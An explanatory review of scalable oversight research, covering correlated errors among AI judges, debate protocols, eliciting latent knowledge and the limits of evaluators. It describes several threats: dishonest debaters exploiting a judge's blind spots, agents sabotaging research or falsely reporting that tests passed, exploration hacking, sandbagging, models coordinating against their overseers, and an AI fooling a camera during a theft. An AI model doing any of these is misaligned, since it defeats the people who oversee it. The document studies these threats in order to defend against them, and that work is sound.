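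Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves, but it can happen without favouritism, because a judge relying on its own knowledge marks the mistakes it shares as right. A judge from a different developer won't prevent this if the two models have learned the same false things.

The same measure helps explain why weak-to-strong training works better on some tasks than others. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the student improved more when its mistakes differed from its supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The supervisors, already trained on the tasks, were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the untrained students.

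Goel and colleagues also found that students learned some things from their supervisors that students trained on correct answers did not. On questions where the supervisor was right and a student trained on correct answers was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Some of this may be chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely produce exactly the same mistakes.

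The student trained on weak labels scored 7.4 points above the untrained student, and the one trained on correct answers scored 11.2 points above it. A student that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the student trained on correct answers got right would score 14.1 points above the untrained student. Using this higher ceiling lowers the performance gap recovered from about 0.46 to 0.33.

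### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each was to models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

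This comparison is between models of similar ability, so it applies most directly to using one leading model to check another. A much weaker judge might share fewer of a strong model's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found signs of this when models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, compared with 0.42 for leading models from different developers. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

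### What shared mistakes do to a panel

Suppose three judges each miss 20% of a system's failures, and an answer has to satisfy all three. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of failures get past the panel (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same failures, 20% get past, the same as with one judge.

Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. If the misses of the three judges in the example were correlated that strongly, any two would both miss a given failure 13% of the time (0.04 + 0.56 × 0.16). The share of failures that all three miss would depend on how those pairs overlap.

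| Failures that get past three judges | One rejection is enough | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 6–13% | 13–27% |
| Identical misses | 20% | 20% |

When three judges' misses are correlated, a majority vote can let through more failures than a single judge would, because judges who usually miss failures in pairs outvote the third. Requiring all three to accept an answer avoids this problem, but then any one judge's false alarm rejects a good answer, and these false alarms add up when they are independent.

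Researchers often summarise the loss as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Ten judges built from five small open models had a lower correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

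The three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The effective number measures independence and doesn't predict accuracy. A panel of six leading models and five small ones had an effective number of 3.8, but its vote was right only 91.5% of the time.

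Some of the correlation between the leading models' errors could come from mistakes in the answer key, because every judge that answers a mislabeled item correctly is marked wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on another 4% of items, their measured errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the result for their ten small judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would matter much less than they would for the leading models.

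*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less benefit from a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges and was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar sets of questions, the best member did better than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

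Kohli found that better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors, even when these methods were given the correct answers. Each correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

### Why comparisons alone can't reveal a judge's bias

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers cannot avoid expert labels by measuring a judge's bias from its own verdicts when the bias is toward a trait that stays fixed for each answer. Many judges, for instance, prefer longer and more elaborate answers, and developers cannot estimate that preference and subtract it, even with a large number of the judge's comparisons.

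In the usual model, the judge's preference for answer A over answer B depends on

(quality of A − quality of B) + *c* × (elaboration of A − elaboration of B)

where *c* is the strength of the bias. Suppose A is plain with a quality of 2, and B is elaborate with a quality of 1. If the judge adds 2 points for elaboration, B seems to be worth 3 and usually wins. A judge with no bias would give exactly the same verdicts if B's quality really were 3. More comparisons can't separate the two explanations, because B is elaborate in every one of them. On 48 sets of real verdicts, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold gave no information at all about *c*.

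Statistical software will still produce an estimate if the analyst supplies an assumption, typically that quality and elaboration are unrelated. On artificial answers where this was true, a correction based on this assumption helped five cheaper judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. On real summaries rated by people, longer ones tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

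Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to collect a few trusted labels and use the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more labels, this test never accepted a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials covered only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%. The test also often rejected helpful corrections. Even with 40 labels, it accepted a correction in only 59% of the cases where elaboration was unrelated to quality.

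The other solution is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version and have the judge compare them. Since the quality is the same, if the judge still consistently prefers one version after the order is swapped, the elaboration must be the reason. This needs no expert labels, but the developer has to suspect that a particular trait biases the judge and be able to change that trait without changing the quality of the answer.

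## When a limited judge can check a stronger debater's argument

The limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies to a judge that gives verdicts on its own. In theory, a judge can do much better when two strong models debate in front of it and both argue as well as possible. A judge that can check only one step of an argument can then settle questions it could never work out alone.

### Settling a long argument with one step

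In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising AI systems by having them debate each other. They analysed this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Their judge stands in for a person with limited time. It works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

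The questions such a judge can decide depend on the help it gets:

- Alone, it can decide the problems it can solve itself, a class called P.
- With one adviser who supplies evidence, it can decide problems in NP, whose "yes" answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. An example is whether a large number has a factor below some limit.
- With two opposing debaters, and a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the question, it can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

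Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P, although nobody has proved that the two differ.

One problem in PSPACE is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Someone who knows only the rules can't tell which side should win from a given position. But if two perfect players finish the game, that person only has to work out who won.

Irving and colleagues also discuss a debate over how many primes there are below 10¹⁰⁰. Alice states a total, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must then split her total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one for her to split again. After 333 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can quickly test whether it is prime. If Alice's first total was right, she can answer truthfully every time and Bob cannot win.

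The same method works on an ordinary argument. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 steps, and Bob knows that step 700 is false. Alice states what she has established by step 500. Bob accepts that and disputes the second half, so 500 steps remain. The next round leaves 250, and after ten rounds only step 700 is left, because ten halvings can reduce up to 1,024 steps to one. The judge checks that one step and rejects the argument.

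The theorem requires little of the judge but assumes extremely capable debaters. To play perfectly, Alice and Bob would need to know exactly how many primes are in any range below 10¹⁰⁰, which no computer could count.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the resulting problem, the obfuscated argument, in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people at OpenAI.

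Suppose Bob knows that the conclusion of the 1,000-step argument is false but not which step is wrong. As far as anyone in the debate can tell, each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Bob can only guess which half contains the flaw at each stage, so he has about one chance in 1,000 of ending at the false step. Otherwise the judge examines a true step and Alice wins, even if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

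The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he insists that a long argument must contain a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

In one real example, a quick test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob runs the test and learns that at least one of her 1,000 statements is false. But if the number is the product of two large primes, no published method would let him find out which statement is false in a reasonable time on today's computers.

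In this case the judge could run the same test and ignore Alice's argument. The problem is serious when the judge can't check Bob's reason for doubting the conclusion, for example when that reason is a pattern that a model has learned from millions of examples. Much of what a strong model knows and a weak evaluator doesn't may be of this kind.

### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced the work an honest debater has to do. Suppose a person could in principle answer a question by following a procedure with 1,000 steps, each requiring a judgement, such as whether a medical trial is relevant to a review. The honest debater predicts and records the person's judgement at every step. If the other debater reports a different result, the honest one looks for a step where their accounts differ, and the person judges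 that step.

The honest debater does only slightly more work than going through the procedure once, and can win even against an opponent with exponentially more computing time. The person makes a small, fixed number of judgements, however long the procedure is.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the proof also assumes that small changes in how likely a person is to give each answer don't change the final result much.

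The bigger assumption is that a suitable procedure exists and that the honest debater can carry it out. This excludes the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which a model uses a learned pattern to detect that a conclusion is false. Such a model has no record of steps small enough for a human to check and compare with its opponent's.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

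1. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, says how probable each smaller claim is.
3. Alice picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the 1,000-step argument, Bob can now give every step a 99.9% probability of being true and still deny the conclusion. His estimates are consistent, because if exactly one step is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is 99.9% likely to be true while the whole argument is certain to fail. If Alice challenges his estimate for a true step, she shows only that he was wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. His only large error is in his estimate for the false step, and finding that step would show that her own argument fails.

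But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates for a sound argument. Honest provers therefore need *stable* arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. A chain in which every step is essential isn't stable. Suppose instead that Alice offers 1,000 pieces of evidence and her conclusion holds as long as at least 900 are true. If each is 99.9% likely to be true, the expected number of false ones is one. The chance that more than 100 are false is then below 1%, even if they tend to be false together, so Bob's small doubts about each piece don't justify rejecting the conclusion.

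Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a proposed change to a program. Alice has to provide enough tests to show that the program probably works, even though Bob doubts that any single test is sufficient evidence.

For problems that debaters can break down this way, they prove that an honest prover can always win against a dishonest estimator if the prover gives a stable argument and can answer the smaller claims correctly. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing, even if the argument is unstable and obfuscated.

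Brown-Cohen and Irving conclude in their forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that stability is needed for the method to be useful but not for it to be safe. If a true claim has only fragile arguments behind it, the judge may reject it, but a dishonest debater still gains nothing on average. How much usefulness is lost depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which the theorems don't determine. Conventional mathematical proofs are an obvious difficulty because one false step can invalidate them. Evidence that a research result is reliable may be easier to arrange in overlapping pieces.

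### How much the judge has to read

A method that requires little work from the debaters could still take too much of the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information, the judge must inspect in a debate to decide correctly. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE/poly, this number only needs to grow with the logarithm of the question's length. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by allowing some fixed advice for questions of each length.

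They also give a limit that is easy to calculate for problems that a circuit, a network of simple logical operations, can solve:

bits the judge must inspect ≤ log₂(number of operations) + 3

The judge needs to inspect at most about 23 bits for a calculation with a million operations and about 33 bits for one with a billion, so a thousandfold increase in operations adds only about ten bits.

This result again assumes perfect debaters, so it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments. The count also treats every bit as equally easy to read, though one bit might record whether two numbers match and another whether an experiment was well designed. A person could spend a week judging the experiment and still get it wrong.

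### The judge in the proofs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a model of the judge that is common in this work. In this model, human judgement is an *oracle*, a function that takes a question and returns yes or no. The debaters and the procedure that runs the debate can all consult the oracle, and the aim is to solve as many kinds of problem as possible with few consultations.

An oracle of this kind always gives the same answer to a question, regardless of fatigue or wording. The proofs take its answers as given. They can show that a debate reaches the conclusion that follows from applying human judgement correctly at every step, but if people are wrong about one of those steps, even a perfectly played debate can reach the wrong answer.

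*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions whether people can supply such judgements at all for AI safety research. For example, debaters might break down the question of whether a new agent is secretly working against its developers. One of the smaller questions could be how much evidence an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model provides about this agent. Experts may disagree about that, and a misjudgement could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Breaking the question down is still useful if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but nobody knows how often they are in this kind of research.

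A judge who gets every individual fact right can still be misled when the debate is too short to include all the relevant facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which debaters reveal one feature of the world at a time. Suppose a company owns a building worth $10 million and owes $300,000 to each of 50 lenders, or $15 million in total. If each side can present only three facts, one debater can point to the building, while the other can show only three of the debts, worth $900,000. A judge who adds up what it has seen will wrongly decide that the company can pay its debts. Kovařík and Carey also found that a losing debater may have a reason to stall.

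### Steering a debate towards the judge's mistakes

A debater can't plan around a judge's random mistakes, and asking the judge again will help. Mistakes that the judge makes every time on the same kind of question are much more dangerous. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting them.

Suppose that, in the 1,000-step argument, the judge consistently gives the wrong verdict on 1% of possible steps, and Alice, the dishonest debater, knows which ones. To defend a false conclusion, she needs at least one false step, so she puts it where the judge will mistake it for true. Bob, the honest debater, finds the flaw and leads the judge to it by halving the argument ten times, but the judge approves the step.

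If the judge's mistakes are scattered at random over the steps, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 is suitable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A judge who is right about 99% of steps could therefore reach the wrong verdict in almost every debate with such a debater. A dishonest Bob can also defeat a sound argument by steering the debate to a true step that the judge wrongly rejects.

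Having several judges vote can reduce the number of weak points. The table shows the chance that a majority misjudges at least one of the 1,000 steps if each judge misjudges 1% of them.

| Jurors | Mistakes independent | A tenth of each juror's mistakes shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 26% | 71% |
| 5 | 1% | 63% |

Five jurors whose mistakes are independent remove almost all of the weak points. But if all the jurors misjudge the same 0.1% of steps, adding more jurors cannot bring the figure below 63%. This is a worst case because it assumes that the debater knows the jurors' weaknesses perfectly, but a debater gets many chances to learn them in training.

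Judges' measured errors suggest that some of this sharing is likely. Elasky and colleagues ran code and puzzle experiments with 20 combinations of model pairing and format. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judge's mistakes were accepting wrong solutions. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, changes in style moved people's verdicts in a predictable direction.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider how to design juries an open question. They ask whether jurors' confidence can be used, how diverse jurors should be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether to mix people and models. They predict that larger juries won't help when all the jurors share a bias.

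Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 provide some evidence on how discussion affects judges. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often (26%) than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs (18%).

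That pattern reversed in seven-judge panels that mixed models and assigned backgrounds. Only 11% of the judges in a correct minority gave in, while 28% of those in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer. So a jury may do best if its members differ, and a jury of similar members may do better to vote without discussion. However, the researchers told these models which general belief to hold, so real jurors might behave differently.

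### Which assumptions experiments could test

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else must be true for debate to make a system safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims, and the table gives examples of tests researchers could use to check them.

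| Claim | What could make it false | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | The agent avoids trying strong moves so that training can't reinforce them | Train a model to hold back on purpose, then see whether debate training recovers its ability |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Obfuscated arguments, or systematic mistakes by the judge | Compare debates where the honest side knows the flaw with ones where it doesn't, and train debaters to find the judge's weak points |
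| The agent stays honest while in use | Its behaviour changes on new kinds of work | Keep training it, and mix in tasks with known answers |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | A few well-chosen errors are enough to do serious harm | Let a team try to sabotage a project with a limited number of false results |

Avoiding strong moves, as in the first row, is called *exploration hacking*. It matters because the theorems describe what happens when both debaters play well, but training only reinforces behaviour that the model tries.

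A test of obfuscated arguments needs arguments for false conclusions, with flaws that the experimenters can find but the debaters can't. The 600-digit number would work for models, because experimenters can create it by multiplying two primes and keep the primes secret. *FindTheFlaws* marks where the errors are in many long solutions, so researchers could also give that information to some honest debaters and withhold it from others.

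Such a test has to be fairly large. If the honest side won 85% of debates when it knew the flaw and 70% when it didn't, researchers would need about 120 debates of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The New York University pilots with judges who couldn't program had ten debates each. Buhl and colleagues also point out that past experiments used shallow debates, which leave little room for obfuscation.

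The fourth claim depends heavily on whether the agent's errors are coordinated. Suppose it takes ten false results out of 100 to wreck a project, and each result has a 1% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more false results is below one in a million. But an agent that is honest 99% of the time across all its work could still give ten dishonest answers on a single project.

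According to the forum version of the safety case, debate would solve *outer alignment*, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour, if we also had guarantees about exploration, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Experiments can show that one of these is missing in today's models, but they provide weaker evidence about future models, which may find moves that no current debater would try.

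### Where Yudkowsky and Irving disagree

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote most of these proposals, debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving had worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had become chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. Yudkowsky has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to destroy humanity. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) contains the exchange.

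Yudkowsky and Irving began by looking for their largest disagreements. Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align AI systems more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, however, Irving said that AI development should slow down now, and that a careful analysis would probably show it should have slowed down earlier. He thought that one company or country would find it hard to slow down alone, but that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed. The two men therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether a technical programme like Irving's could succeed.

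Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people who rate AI systems make regular, predictable errors, so a system trained on their ratings learns the errors along with what they meant to teach. This applies directly to debate. Irving accepts much of the argument, since the safety case lists systematic human error as an open problem. They disagree about whether researchers can find and limit such errors well enough before the systems become dangerous. Irving treats this as a research problem that juries, better questions and experiments with people might solve. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system would find errors that its overseers didn't know about.

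Yudkowsky's other objection is that sufficiently intelligent systems could learn to coordinate, and setting them against each other would then no longer work. The proofs don't cover this because they assume that each debater is trying to win. To let a false answer pass, both debaters would have to give up the reward for exposing the other, and the case for debate depends on training making that unlikely.

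The evidence on this point is limited but slightly favours Irving. In the debate training at Google DeepMind, the critic rarely conceded, even though it was a copy of the model it criticised. But those models had no evident ability to reason about a joint plan, which is what Yudkowsky's objection is about.

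## Failures that look the same as success to the evaluator

Even in a well-run debate, the judge must answer the last question correctly. If everything the judge can observe is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, the verdict will be the same in both cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* whether developers could train the AI to report the difference the judge cannot observe.

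### A diamond that only seems safe

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, most of them too complicated for a person to follow. Its predictor forecasts what the camera would show after each sequence, and the AI chooses one whose video people would approve of. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture of it. Both videos would show the diamond in its place.

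The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the video correctly, so information about the tampering exists somewhere inside the AI. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

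This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has inferred, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

| Is the diamond still there? | Diamond safe | Obvious theft | Hidden theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person watching the video | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
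| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get ten wrong because the theft was hidden. Both reporters match the 990 correct labels, so those cases don't favor either one. On the other ten, the direct translator scores worse because it answers honestly, while the human simulator matches the wrong labels.

Developers could try other ways to favour honesty, such as rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a collection of proposals and objections, describes how the human simulator could earn this reward too. It could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the many scenes that fit the video to describe. Its answers would vary, but they still wouldn't report what the predictor had inferred.

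None of this proves that training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. In 2021, they thought many promising approaches remained untried. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students copied some of their teachers' mistakes and corrected others, so actual training can produce something between the two reporters.

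### Four situations that look like two

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general theory of what evaluators can't tell apart. It describes an evaluator by a *partition*, a sorting of situations into groups whose members all look the same to the evaluator. Because the evaluator's verdict depends only on what it can observe, it must give the same verdict to everything in a group.

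Suppose each solution has a final answer of 3 or 8 and reasoning that is either sound or flawed. One judge reads only the final answer, and a second judge reads only the reasoning.

| Solution | What the first judge sees | What the second judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 3, sound reasoning | 3 | Sound |
| Answer 3, flawed reasoning | 3 | Flawed |
| Answer 8, sound reasoning | 8 | Sound |
| Answer 8, flawed reasoning | 8 | Flawed |

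The first judge can sort these four solutions into only two groups. If the right answer is 3, the judge must treat the first two solutions the same, even though one of them reached 3 by luck.

In what Mahran calls the echo test, the first judge tests other systems by sending each one a solution and asking for a matching one. It accepts any reply it can't distinguish from the solution it sent.

- A sharp system can tell all four solutions apart. It replies with a sound solution that has the same final answer, and passes every time.
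- A system like the judge notices only the final answer. It can give exactly the same replies, so it also passes every time.
- A third system misreads 8 as 3. It gives the same reply to both, so it must fail on one of them.

A pass on all four solutions shows that a system can tell apart everything the judge can, but not whether it can tell apart anything more. Mahran proves that this limit applies to every test the judge can grade, so harder questions don't help unless the judge also learns to make finer distinctions.

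Passing guarantees only that a system can tell things apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. For example, a program that copies its input passes the echo test even though it can't solve anything.

The lack of a maximum matters most when developers want to show that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. A stronger model that knows how a weaker one behaves could give exactly the same replies, and no test based on replies alone could distinguish the two. Treating a failed echo test as a sign of concealment would make things worse, because it would flag the third system, which really is weak, but never a stronger system posing as the judge's equal.

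### What lookalikes do to the error rates

Suppose a strong system gives 950 correct answers and 50 wrong ones. The judge can recognise 30 of the wrong answers, but the other 20 look exactly like the correct ones. To catch any of those 20, it has to reject answers that look correct. If it rejects a random 10% of them, on average it catches two of the 20 and throws out 95 correct answers.

Among answers that look the same to the judge, the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate always add up to 100%. A stricter cut-off or a larger bonus for accuracy can't change that unless it leads the judge to notice something new. The theory doesn't establish how many wrong answers look like correct ones, so experiments have to measure it.

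### What a second evaluator adds

In the example with four solutions, each judge can sort the solutions into only two groups, but together the two judges can tell all four apart. Another judge who reads only the final answer would add no new distinctions, although a vote might still cancel out random mistakes. A developer choosing a second evaluator should look for one with different blind spots from the first. Correlated errors make panels less useful for the same reason.

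The two judges together can demand more of the sharp system. If it keeps replying with sound solutions, it now fails whenever they send a flawed one. But the system that notices only the final answer fails in the same cases, so the judges still can't tell whether the sharp system is hiding its ability or lacks it.

Mahran applies the same idea to a system that controls one source of information about itself. Suppose an AI agent reports whether a program passed its tests, and a log that the agent can't alter records only whether the tests ran. The agent can report a pass when the tests failed, because the log is the same whether the program passes or fails. But if the agent reports a pass when the tests never ran, anyone who compares the report with the log can catch it. In general, the agent can use its report to hide only the differences that no other source records.

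Help from a critic can also change what a judge can tell apart, as it did in some of Elasky and colleagues' code experiments. Mahran's limit applies to a judge with its current tools and instructions, so a blind spot need not be permanent.

### How much the theory assumes

The paper assumes that an evaluator either can or can't tell two situations apart, and that a system's reply depends only on the current question. Real evaluators are less consistent, and many systems remember earlier questions or choose their replies partly at random.

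Mahran considers a system that can't tell 3 from 8 and guesses at random. If it replies with 3 with probability *p* and with 8 otherwise, it gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. If the judge sends each solution five times, the system gets all ten right with probability at most 1/4⁵, or less than once in a thousand attempts. Repeating questions can therefore expose this kind of weakness, but only if the judge happens to ask about the pair that the system confuses, and for most tasks nobody could test every pair.

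The theorem shows only that suitable replies exist, but perfect concealment also requires the stronger system to predict and reproduce the weaker one's behavior.

Developers who can alter a model have other ways to expose its hidden failures. Mahran cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, but in all 17 combinations of model and test, it raised the scores of models instructed to underperform. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only tests that leave the model unchanged.

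*What Lies Beyond Perception* is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and nobody has tested its predictions. Its central step follows almost directly from the definitions and is hard to dispute. It is less certain how well exact groups describe people and language models.

### Why no procedure can check every program

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), also a single-author preprint, makes a different argument for the limits of oversight, drawn from the theory of computation. It relies partly on Rice's theorem (1953), which rules out any procedure that could decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property.

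No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a user's files. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P finishes. We would write a new program that simulates P safely and deletes the files once P has finished. The new program would delete the files exactly when P finishes, so checking it would settle whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

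Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No procedure can decide in every case whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. A more capable supervisor wouldn't solve this, because the supervisor would need checking too.

One reply is that real computers have limited memory. Gumbau Mezquita cites Melo and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can avoid the problem by building only finite systems that are certain to stop. Gumbau Mezquita responds that no guarantee can cover all finite systems, and that checking even one may take far too long, but accepts that a checker could in principle verify one fixed, finite system at one moment.

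That concession leaves room for a lot of useful checking, because a developer doesn't need a checker that can classify every program. The checker could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", and the developer could use only the programs marked "safe". This would exclude some safe programs but let no unsafe ones through. However, for the properties people care about most, today's large language models would probably all be marked "can't tell".

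A single output, such as a pair of proposed factors, is often much easier to check than the system that produced it. The theorem also applies to every checking procedure, however capable, so it doesn't explain why a weak evaluator should do worse than a strong one.

### The failures missing from an answer key

A test with known answers can contain only failures that somebody was able to identify, so it may not show how often failures go unnoticed. Suppose a strong system gives 100 wrong answers, and the experts who write the answer key notice 80 of them. The key lists the other 20 as correct. If a weak evaluator catches 60 of the 80 and none of the 20, its measured catch rate is 75%, although the true rate is 60%. If it did catch one of the 20, that would count as a false rejection.

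When researchers plant errors themselves, they avoid mistakes in the answer key, but the test contains only the kinds of failure they thought to include.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results, and the model worked from a list of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They address open questions, whereas earlier AI successes often came from competition problems with known answers. Open questions are harder and slower to verify, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

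For some of the results, a very limited evaluator is enough. OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The checking program couldn't have found these proofs, but it will reject one with a false step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

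About 42% of the main results in the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others may contain errors. The first three withdrawals were due to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts.

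Press accounts disagree about who found the problems. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them.

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, and all 17 changes are 2.4%. Both figures count only the mistakes people found in the first few days, so neither is an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

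Mathematicians also have limited time and may not be able to follow a given manuscript. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of their favourite problems. A reader who can't understand a proof might not be able to tell whether it is flawed or sound.

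Knowing the answer to a research problem doesn't always make a solution easy to check. First Proof is a set of ten research problems that the mathematicians who set them had already solved. AI models solved about eight between them, but also produced thousands of pages of worthless work, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Some models' solutions had a crucial mistake buried deep in a tedious calculation. Someone who knows one proof still has to work through a different one to check it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

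### Research that people judge badly

Mathematics at least has an agreed standard for what counts as a proof. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider work that has no clear standard and that people tend to judge wrongly. People are good at telling whether a picture contains a bus, even though there is no precise rule for it. It is much harder to judge what an experiment on today's model shows about its successor.

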